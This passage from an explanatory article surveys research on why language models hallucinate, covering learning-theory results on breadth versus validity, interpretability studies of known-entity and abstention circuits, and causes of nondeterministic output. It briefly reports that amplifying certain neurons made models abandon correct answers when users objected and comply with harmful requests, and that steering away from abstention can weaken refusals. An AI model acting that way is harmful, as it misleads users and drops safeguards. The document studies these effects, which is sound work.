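The number example shows why naming is harder. The adversary reveals 1, 2 and 3, and then only powers of ten, until the player names "1, 2, 3 and the powers of ten". The player must eventually name this language, because it may be the right answer. The adversary then reveals 4, followed by more powers of ten, until the player names "1, 2, 3, 4 and the powers of ten", and so on. Over the whole game the adversary reveals every positive number, so the secret language was all the positive numbers, and the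 player has given a wrong answer infinitely often.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator avoids this problem by following a cautious rule. At each step it examines a longer part of the list and discards every candidate that lacks a revealed string. It then keeps only the candidates that lie inside every surviving candidate earlier on the list. These form a chain of smaller and smaller sets, which eventually includes the secret language permanently. The generator outputs strings from the smallest set it has reached. Early on, this set may be too large, making some of the output invalid. Once the generator reaches the secret language or a smaller set after it in the chain, all of its output is valid. The generator cannot detect when this has happened, so it keeps moving to smaller sets.

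The output can therefore become extremely narrow. In the number example, a cautious generator would output only powers of ten even if every positive number were valid. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an English equivalent, a program that describes itself as good, then very good, then very very good, and so on forever. It never writes an invalid sentence, but it covers almost none of the language. Theorists call this mode collapse, a term from earlier work on generative networks that produced only a few kinds of output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every generator that stops making errors must lose breadth this way.

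### Why full breadth gives the language away

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) consider the strictest meaning of breadth. They define a generator's range at each stage as the set of all strings it could output. A generator has full breadth if its range eventually contains every valid string it has not yet seen. They prove that if a list of languages does not allow identification, no generator of a very general kind can have full breadth and also exclude every invalid string. This kind includes every program that writes one token at a time, including today's language models, even when they use tools such as a code interpreter.

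Most infinite lists of interest do not allow identification. Even the list of regular languages does not, although these are far simpler than human languages. One regular language is the set of all strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's.

The proof shows that a generator with full breadth and no errors would let an observer identify the secret language. The generator's range would exactly match the unseen part of that language, so the observer could test each candidate against the range and eventually settle on the right one. For most lists of candidates, identifying the language is impossible, so the generator cannot exist for those lists.

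In the number example, the adversary again reveals 1, 2 and 3, followed only by powers of ten. A generator with full breadth and no errors must eventually narrow its range to the unrevealed powers of ten, because those may be the only other valid numbers. The adversary then reveals 4, waits for the generator to narrow its range again, and keeps repeating this with new numbers. If all the positive numbers turn out to be valid, the generator will have left out nearly all of them infinitely often.

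Kalavasis and colleagues also proved this result without an adversary, for training examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In the same setting, if a generator gives up breadth, the probability that it can produce anything invalid falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

The original proof required that a program could check whether a given string was in the generator's range. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) removed this condition in a follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation*. They also let the generator leave out a finite number of valid strings, which makes the task possible for some additional lists, but still not for the regular languages. If the generator must also eventually stop changing its range, the task is again impossible for those additional lists.

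Of all the proofs, this one comes closest to the claim that every fluent system must hallucinate. But full breadth requires much more than fluency. The generator must be able to eventually output every valid string, including every true statement that its examples leave open, which no human writer could do.

### What examples of invalid text would change

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that full breadth without errors is possible for every countable list if the generator also sees strings labelled as invalid.

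Valid examples alone can never rule out a candidate that is too large. If the secret language is 1, 2, 3 and the powers of ten, no valid example will contradict the guess that all positive numbers are valid, but an invalid example such as 4 will. With both kinds of example, the player can go down the list and use the first candidate that fits everything so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the secret language. Each one either lacks some valid string or contains some invalid one, so the examples eventually rule it out, and the player reaches the right language and stays there.

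Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that post-training feedback could supply examples of invalid text, since it marks some of a model's output as bad. In their theory, such feedback reduces hallucination without causing mode collapse. The theorem assumes that the labels are correct and that every invalid string eventually appears with a label, which no real training set could provide. Still, it shows that the conflict between breadth and validity comes from learning only from valid text.

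### Covering a share of the language

A generator could miss infinitely many valid strings and still be broad. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, therefore measure breadth as a proportion. They rank the strings of the secret language, for example by importance, and count how many of the first n the generator outputs before the adversary reveals them. Breadth is then

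lower density = lim inf |D ∩ K[n]| / n as n → ∞

where K[n] is the set of the first n strings of the secret language, and D is the set of valid strings that the generator outputs first. The "lim inf" is the lowest level to which the share keeps returning as n grows. The powers of ten have a density of 0 among the positive numbers, because they make up only three of the first 100 and seven of the first million.

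Kleinberg and Mullainathan's cautious generator can have density 0. Kleinberg and Wei built a generator that makes only finitely many errors and has density at least 1/8 for every countable list. Later in 2025, they raised the guaranteed density to 1/2, the best possible value, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*. Cai and colleagues have since found a simpler generator with the same guarantee, and a computer has checked the proof.

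The generator misses half of the strings because the adversary can take them first, not because it has to avoid errors. The adversary can do this even if the generator knows the secret language from the start, by always revealing the highest-ranked string that neither player has used. With nine outputs per turn, a formula in Kleinberg and Wei (2026), *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, would put the benchmark at 9/10. Cai and colleagues also show that a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary must fix its order in advance.

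In the number example, a simple rule achieves a density of 1/2. Whenever the adversary reveals an ordinary number (one that is not a power of ten), the generator outputs the smallest ordinary number that neither player has used. Otherwise it outputs the smallest unused power of ten. If all positive numbers are valid, the generator outputs one ordinary number for each one the adversary reveals, so it gets about half of them. If only a finite set and the powers of ten are valid, the adversary can reveal ordinary numbers only finitely often, so the generator outputs only finitely many invalid numbers.

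This generator still lacks full breadth as Kalavasis and colleagues define it. But it avoids the kind of mode collapse in which a generator covers only a vanishing share of the language, so a generator can stop making errors without collapsing in that way.

Training text never contains everything that is valid, so Kleinberg and Wei also studied an adversary that reveals only part of the secret language. The generator can still guarantee half the density of the revealed part, such as 20% when the revealed part has a density of 40%. It again makes only finitely many errors.

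### When errors continue or time runs short

Real models do not stop making errors after some point. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow infinitely many errors and limit only their long-run rate. A generator that errs at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on has a rate of 0 because its errors become ever rarer. The paper proves that for every error rate above 0 and up to 100%, some collection of languages can be generated at that rate but no lower. The same holds when the generator must also reach a given density from 0 to 1/2.

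These results concern uncountable collections, which are too large to list even in an infinite sequence. One example is the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, where the adversary can make every output wrong by never revealing a number that the generator has already named. The languages that a finite grammar or computer program can describe form a countable collection, because there are only countably many descriptions, so the earlier guarantee of finitely many errors and a density of 1/2 still holds for them. Uncountable collections are relevant to arbitrary facts such as birthdays if the number of such facts has no limit.

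Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that a generator can have a low error rate even when most of its distinct strings are wrong, because it may repeat the correct ones often and the incorrect ones rarely. They therefore prove similar results for generators that are not allowed to repeat strings.

Deadlines make errors useful even for countable lists. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026), a string counts towards density only if the generator outputs it by its deadline, which is earlier for higher-ranked strings. Ganju and colleagues prove that for some lists, any generator that eventually stops erring has a density of 0, however generous the deadlines are.

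The number example is one of these lists. The adversary reveals 1, 2 and 3, and then only powers of ten for a very long time. A generator guaranteed to stop making errors must eventually stop trying other numbers, because all of them may be invalid. If they are valid, it misses the deadlines for 4, 5, 6 and a long run of numbers after them. A generator that keeps trying other numbers at ever longer intervals avoids this long run of misses. If those numbers are invalid, they make up a share of its output that shrinks toward zero.

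Ganju and colleagues prove that a vanishing error rate is enough to restore the density of 1/2, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. If each deadline is the square of the string's rank, so that the 10th string is due by step 100 and the 100th by step 10,000, the error rate must fall more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. 1/√t is 1% at step 10,000 and 0.1% at step one million. If deadlines were instead proportional to rank, with the 100th string due by step 1,000 and the 1,000th by step 10,000, the generator would have to devote a fixed share of its output to guesses, so its error rate could not vanish.

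This supports a version of the trade-off claim. A generator that must cover a fixed share of an unknown language by set deadlines has to keep making some errors, though how rare they can become depends on the deadlines.

A set with a density of 1/2 can also have large gaps. Take all the positive whole numbers and remove the 11 numbers from 1,024 to 1,034, the 21 numbers from 1,048,576 to 1,048,596, and similar stretches starting at all the other powers of two. The remaining numbers have a density of 1, but the gaps grow without limit. Language models represent texts as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, so a gap could correspond to a missing topic or style.

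Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, require the generator to cover a share of every sufficiently long stretch. They prove that for some countable lists, every generator that eventually stops erring must leave arbitrarily large gaps. The number example is too simple to force such gaps, and a generator can still guarantee 1/2 there. The lists that force them contain candidates nested inside one another in a more complicated way.

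In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei worked out the best possible local share for every secret language when the strings lie along a line. Every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs for some list, and a single generator can achieve the best value for every language on its list. When the strings lie in a space with two or more dimensions, a generator that achieves the best value for one secret language may have to do worse on another.

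The table compares the requirements for countable lists.

| What the generator must cover | Result if it may make only finitely many errors |
|---|---|
| Every unseen valid string | Possible only if the list allows identification |
| All but finitely many valid strings | Possible for slightly more lists |
| A share of the highest-ranked strings | 1/2 for every list |
| The same share, by a deadline | 0 for some lists; a vanishing error rate restores 1/2 if the deadlines are loose enough |
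| A share of every long stretch, with strings on a line | Anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list and the secret language |

### How closely the game resembles a real assistant

The impossibility results do not depend on how the generator works, so they apply to even a better neural network as long as the rules of the game hold. Most of the possibility results set no limit on computing power, so they show only what a generator could do in principle. The rules also differ in several ways from how people use a real assistant.

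Because the game has no end, a generator could err for the first trillion steps and still count as one that stops erring. Such a generator would have no practical use for anyone who needs answers soon. But if the list of candidate languages is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough for a generator to stop erring, whichever language the adversary picks and whatever order the examples come in. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, point to this stronger guarantee in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work. Finite lists also always allow identification in the limit, so the theorem against full breadth does not apply to them.

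But a finite list can be extremely long. The birthdays of 100 people allow about 10²⁵⁶ combinations, and a player could identify the right one only after seeing every date in the examples. These theorems therefore cannot predict how often a model invents a birthday. The bound based on facts that appear only once does address that rate.

An adversary that orders the examples to cause as much trouble as possible is also unrealistic. People do not write to mislead a generator, and real text has regularities that help a model predict it. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the conflict between full breadth and validity remains when the examples are random, but their theorem still covers the worst case among the languages on a list. It does not show that English, or the set of true statements in English, is a hard case.

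Full breadth also doesn't depend on how often a generator outputs a string. A model whose range contains one false sentence fails the test, however unlikely it is to write that sentence. Language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so unless the selection step excludes some tokens, almost any string is in their range. By this standard, such models hallucinate however accurate they are in practice. Users care about how often they encounter errors, and Suzuki and colleagues measure that frequency.

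The basic game also has no questions, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to a version in which the adversary supplies the beginning of a text for the generator to complete. The generator must still produce something new each time, so it cannot abstain or get credit for repeating what it has seen. But a user who asks for someone's birthday wants the date given in the training text, or "I don't know" if the text does not give one.

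In the number example, a program asked whether 37 is valid could say yes if the adversary has revealed 37, and otherwise say that it does not know. It would never be wrong, and it could answer more questions with every example. The theorems on generation in the limit measure how much unseen valid text a generator covers, so, like the bound for base models, they do not rule out an assistant that handles facts this way and still writes freely.

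## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

To answer only when it has learned the relevant fact, an assistant needs some internal signal of whether it has. Researchers have found such signals in several models, but the signals often fail to prevent false answers. It is also unclear how much researchers can strengthen them without damaging the model's other abilities.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

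A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes thousands of numbers for every token. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. Because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, researchers also look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that match something a person can name, such as basketball. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a few active features at a time.

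A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to predict something about the output, such as whether an answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that it affects what the model writes. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen, weaken or delete a feature while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

In early work from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues questioned language models directly and showed that they can predict whether their own answers are correct, with roughly calibrated confidence scores (recounted in Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*). Other researchers then trained probes to predict correctness and reported accuracies of 80–90%.

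Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that such a probe may only be detecting hard questions, so its contribution is how far it beats a classifier given the question but not the model's internal numbers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe's advantage was 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Some models therefore carry a much stronger internal sign of whether they are right than others, and size does not explain the difference.

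### A default that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such a sign works. The team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the model from 30 million features, traced which features influenced which, and tested the results by intervening in the original model.

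One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any conversation, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model's reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen these "can't answer" features. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

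Experiments that altered the model's features supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known" features in the Batkin conversation, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features in the Jordan conversation, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same circuit can produce a hallucination without tampering. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked about the less famous Josh Batson, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy, and weakening them enough in the Karpathy conversation made the model decline to answer. The circuit thus seems to respond to how familiar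 a name is, which is a poor indicator of whether the model has the requested fact.

Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be very strong compared with normal activity, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. Their tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The work shows that some hallucinations arise this way, but it does not establish how many do.

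### The same signal before post-training

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature responded to known names of all four kinds, such as the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

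The researchers found these features in the base model and used them to steer the chat model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model, which has 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), made it abstain on nearly all questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. When the researchers removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, the model abstained much less often.

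Strengthening the known-name feature had a weaker effect, making the model only slightly less likely to decline to answer. In one example, the unaltered model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. After the intervention, it answered 1 August 1994. The interventions were large, around twice the size of the model's normal internal state. Their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

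This result helps explain the default claim. A base model has some internal signal of which names it has information about, but pretraining does not favour abstaining, so the model still names a sport for Michael Batkin. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training reuses this signal to make the model abstain.

The unknown-name feature affects recall as well as the choice to abstain. Some parts of the model use the last token of a name to retrieve facts about it, and strengthening the feature made them use that token less, even for famous names. Turning the feature up could therefore stop the model from recalling some facts it has learned.

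### How a sign of ignorance fails to reach the output

A model can also answer when its internal state does indicate it should abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The study used 1,000 questions from each of three sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones had no definitive answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or lacked a document needed to work out the answer.

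Nguyen and colleagues looked at the model's scores for the first token of its answer. They divided the possible tokens into those that typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know", and all the others. They then defined

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

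The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average (an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find out which parts of a model set the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave a dial to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP sublayer, which processes information at each token. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open every dial and, in a separate run, to close them all. A part whose dial stayed closed despite the pressure to open promotes abstention, while one whose dial stayed open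 despite the pressure to close promotes answering. In the median model, these parts made up 5.2% of the total.

The parts that promote answering tend to come earlier, and support for answering builds up over roughly the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model ends up answering. If the model abstains, later parts push the margin sharply below zero. If it answers an unanswerable question, this correction comes later and is too small to prevent the answer.

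Nguyen and colleagues tested the two groups by amplifying them up to threefold.

| Change to the model | Answerable questions on which it abstained | Unanswerable questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify the parts that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify the parts that promote abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other by a similar amount. Amplifying the answering parts to an extreme almost eliminated needless abstention. But amplifying the abstaining parts even a thousandfold left many unsupported answers.

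Deleting the parts that promote answering unexpectedly made the models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Average AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 after deleting the same number of other parts at random. The parts that push a model to answer therefore also carry much of the information about whether it should, so removing them is not a remedy.

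Reading the circuit worked better than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's parts and used it to decide when the model should abstain. The share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 points to 81.4%, and needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures suggest that most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The classifier also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two question sets it had not been trained on, and the method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

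These models thus contain some of the information they need to abstain, but it doesn't fully affect what they write. However, the study covers only unanswerable questions. A question about a stranger's birthday has a definite answer that the model may never have learned, and the same circuit may not control how the model responds to it.

### The dispute over hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also looked for the source of invention, but in individual neurons. They had six open models answer each trivia question ten times, and for each model they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without abstaining. They then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the activity of as few neurons as possible while the model wrote the key words of its answer. The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of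 the model's neurons.

On new trivia questions, the classifier correctly labelled 70% to 84% of answers as true or hallucinated, depending on the model. Classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons got 56% to 68% right. The selected neurons also did better on biomedical questions, with 66% to 76% correct compared with 53% to 67%. On questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine, the classifier was right 72% to 97% of the time for five models, but only 43% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

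Gao and colleagues also amplified these neurons, which generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to follow misleading text, to drop a correct answer when a user objected, and to comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote compliance broadly, and that hallucination is one result. Activity in the neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, and post-training had changed the neurons little. Both findings fit the view that the tendency to invent answers begins in pretraining.

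Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the neurons that signal hallucination in one kind of task also signal it in others. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of task: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 within a task but only 0.563 when applied to a different one, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. In one model, the neurons that signalled errors in code tended to signal correct answers in moral judgement.

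This contradicts Gao and colleagues less than it seems to, because they tested only factual questions, and several of the tasks here involve no facts that a model could invent. In the finance task, for example, the model labels the sentiment of a sentence, and a wrong label is hardly a hallucination. The result still rules out a single set of neurons that detects every kind of mistake.

The intervention results fit less well with the idea that these neurons cause hallucination. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three models, the error rate changed by only 0.19 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that the neurons indicate hallucination but do not control it. They also note that Gao and colleagues measured compliance, not factual accuracy, when they intervened.

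Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two 4-billion-parameter models. For Gemma 3 4B, detection again worked on trivia (AUROC 0.811) and biomedical questions (0.974), but it worked less well on questions from web searches (0.628). Classifiers trained on one of these question sets also did better than chance on the others.

The specific neurons selected, however, were largely interchangeable. Of the 22 that the method selected for Gemma across the three sets, 19 rose and fell closely with neurons it had not selected. Running the selection again on a resampled version of the same data gave a noticeably different list, and no neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets. The signal is real but spread over many neurons, and the method selects only a few of them.

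Switching off the selected neurons slightly lowered accuracy in both models, from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in one and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in the other. Cavus and colleagues regard this as evidence that the neurons affect the output, but one would hope that removing a cause of hallucination would raise accuracy. They counted abstentions as incorrect, so part of the drop could come from correct answers that turned into abstentions.

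### Steering small models towards abstention

Two studies from November 2026 tried to control whether a model declines to answer by adding a fixed pattern of changes, called a direction, to its internal numbers. Both used only small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the models behind current assistants.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons to abstain in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For missing knowledge, they paired questions that differed only in a name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the non-existent novel *Starlight Reverie*. They used the average difference in the model's internal state between such pairs as the direction for missing knowledge.

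Adding a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. This direction overlapped with the one for harmful requests. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model invented an actress for a nonexistent film character. They warn that reducing excessive abstention could likewise weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

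Kazei's experiments suggest that such a direction may control only how an answer begins. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, whose abstentions nearly all open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei took 30 questions the model had answered correctly, 30 it had answered wrongly and 30 on which it had abstained. Kazei then pushed the model's internal state towards or away from abstention just before the first word of its answer.

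| What the model did at first | After a push towards abstention | After a push away from abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 57% correct, 30% wrong | 93% correct, 7% wrong |
| Answered wrongly | 30% abstained | 10% abstained |
| Abstained | 100% abstained | 77% wrong, 17% abstained |

After the model's internal state was pushed towards abstention, 97% of the wrong answers began with the wording of an abstention, but most still went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with that wording, without changing its internal state, also led to abstention about a third of the time. The push also damaged many correct answers. Pushing the other way turned most abstentions into false answers, so it rarely revealed hidden knowledge.

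Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. A very strong push turned 87% of its wrong answers into abstentions, while pushes no larger than its normal internal state did so for 30% to 40%.

Kazei also found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something prompts it to abstain, the opposite of Claude 3.5 Haiku's default. In this test, Qwen abstained only on questions about events after its training data ended. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, abstaining on 97.5% of the later questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. If that is right, developers can change whether a fluent model attempts an answer when it lacks the fact.

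### What happens to the model's other abilities

If a model used the same mechanisms to write fluently and to invent answers, suppressing invention would damage its other abilities. Patel and colleagues came closest to testing this. Using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, they looked in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for features that were more active when the model was uncertain, wrong, or both.

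Only some of the uncertainty features were essential to accuracy. Deleting a single one near the end of Llama cut its accuracy by 10.2 points, and the most harmful deletion in Gemma lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Of the 160 uncertainty features tested in Llama, however, 63 passed a screen for features whose deletion did not harm accuracy, and deleting all 63 together barely changed it.

Most features linked only to wrong answers had little or no effect when deleted. But deleting 55 features linked to both uncertainty and error raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, though the gain in Gemma was only 0.2 points. The deletion also cut Llama's uncertainty by 75%, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over the four options. The altered model was still wrong on 37% of the questions but looked far more confident, which would make it harder to tell when it should abstain.

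Reading the features while leaving them in place helped more. Patel and colleagues used just three of the mixed features to decide when the model should abstain. It then answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 38 to 10, but correct answers also fell, from about 62 to 43. Losing those correct answers does make the model less useful, but the loss comes from an imperfect signal, not from damage to the model's language.

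Few studies have tested how these interventions affect the quality of the writing. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that suppressing neurons associated with invented references left all of the output in the required format, which shows only that the model could still produce well-formed output. Itai and colleagues found that steering in the early layers often made the text break down, for example into repetition, while steering in the middle layers mostly did not. They did not measure fluency beyond that. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons they identified is not enough to control hallucination while keeping a model helpful. A fuller test would have a model write at length on many subjects before and after an intervention, and compare both the quality of the prose and the number of false statements.

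## How predictable and steerable the output is

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The output depends on how the software picks a token using those probabilities, how the server runs the calculation and how the user words the request. Engineers can remove nearly all the variation caused by token selection and the server, but doing so corrects few false answers.

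### Temperature and the repeated wrong date

The model first gives every token a score. The selection step then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(score/T) / (sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens)

Here e is about 2.718 and T is the temperature. The table shows the rounded results for three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
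|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

A lower temperature does prevent some errors. Suppose users ask a calibrated model for many people's birthdays, and each time it gives one date a probability of 90% and two others 5% each. At temperature 1 it answers correctly 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 81.5% of the time, and at temperature 0 it does so 90% of the time. But if the training text never gave the date, the chance of a right answer stays at about 1 in 365 at any temperature. At temperature 0 the model also repeats the same date each time, so the user doesn't see the different birthdays for one person that would have shown it was guessing.

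### Why developers kept the random draw

Older models needed some randomness to write readable prose. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell into loops when the software searched for the most probable text. Each repetition of a phrase made another more probable. People also choose less predictable words than such a search does, so even text that did not loop was blander than human writing.

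Drawing from all the tokens caused the opposite problem, because improbable tokens are so numerous that one gets picked fairly often. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With a share of 90% and a temperature of 1, the selection step in the example above would keep only the first two tokens, which total 91%.

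Current assistants loop much less often, but some still lose some fluency without the random draw. In 2025, Alibaba told users of its Qwen3 models to avoid greedy decoding when the model reasons before answering, because it could cause endless repetition.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Even at temperature 0, a commercial service can give different answers to the same request. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to how servers group requests.

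Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the rounding drops the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The model's scores for possible next tokens therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. Usually this doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

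Thinking Machines Lab showed that repeating the same multiplication on the same graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time. This rules out the common explanation that output varies because the chip's many parts finish their work in random order. Fixing the starting point of the random number generator does not stop the variation, because that controls only the randomness of the selection step, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

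Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city.

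The laboratory then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. On a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program that many organisations use to run open models, built on the fix. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the overhead of the SGLang version as about 34%.

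Making one user's output reproducible can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in one case a single such request cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why services rarely offer the option. It proposes generating all text at full speed, checking only the requests that need reproducible output, and regenerating any tokens that fail the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to the same size.

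Besides batching, output can vary because servers often store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies how this can change the output even when requests arrive one at a time. *Vosti* (2026) argues that reproducibility therefore has to hold across the whole serving system. All these remedies reduce speed or take engineering effort, but they don't change the model or narrow the range of subjects it can write about, so fluency doesn't require this kind of unpredictability.

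### The same question in other words

Exact reproducibility helps less when a question is reworded, because the model is then processing a different text. Two people who want the same fact rarely ask for it in the same words.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi tested 16 open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They changed only the presentation, for example by shuffling the options or the worked examples in the prompt. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy stayed at about 35%, varying by less than half a percentage point between arrangements. Its answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

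The 60% figure comes from a strict test, in which one different answer among many versions makes a question count as unstable. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a question get the same answer, and called the question stable if that chance was at least 80%. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models typically scored 25–30%, but gave stable correct answers to only 15–20% of the questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test compared the probabilities they gave to fixed options instead of having them write answers.

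Stable answers can be wrong too. One question described a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the order of the answer options changed, Llama 3 8B switched between drugs, while the version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, stayed the same when the prompt changed, while many more of those on Med-HALT varied.

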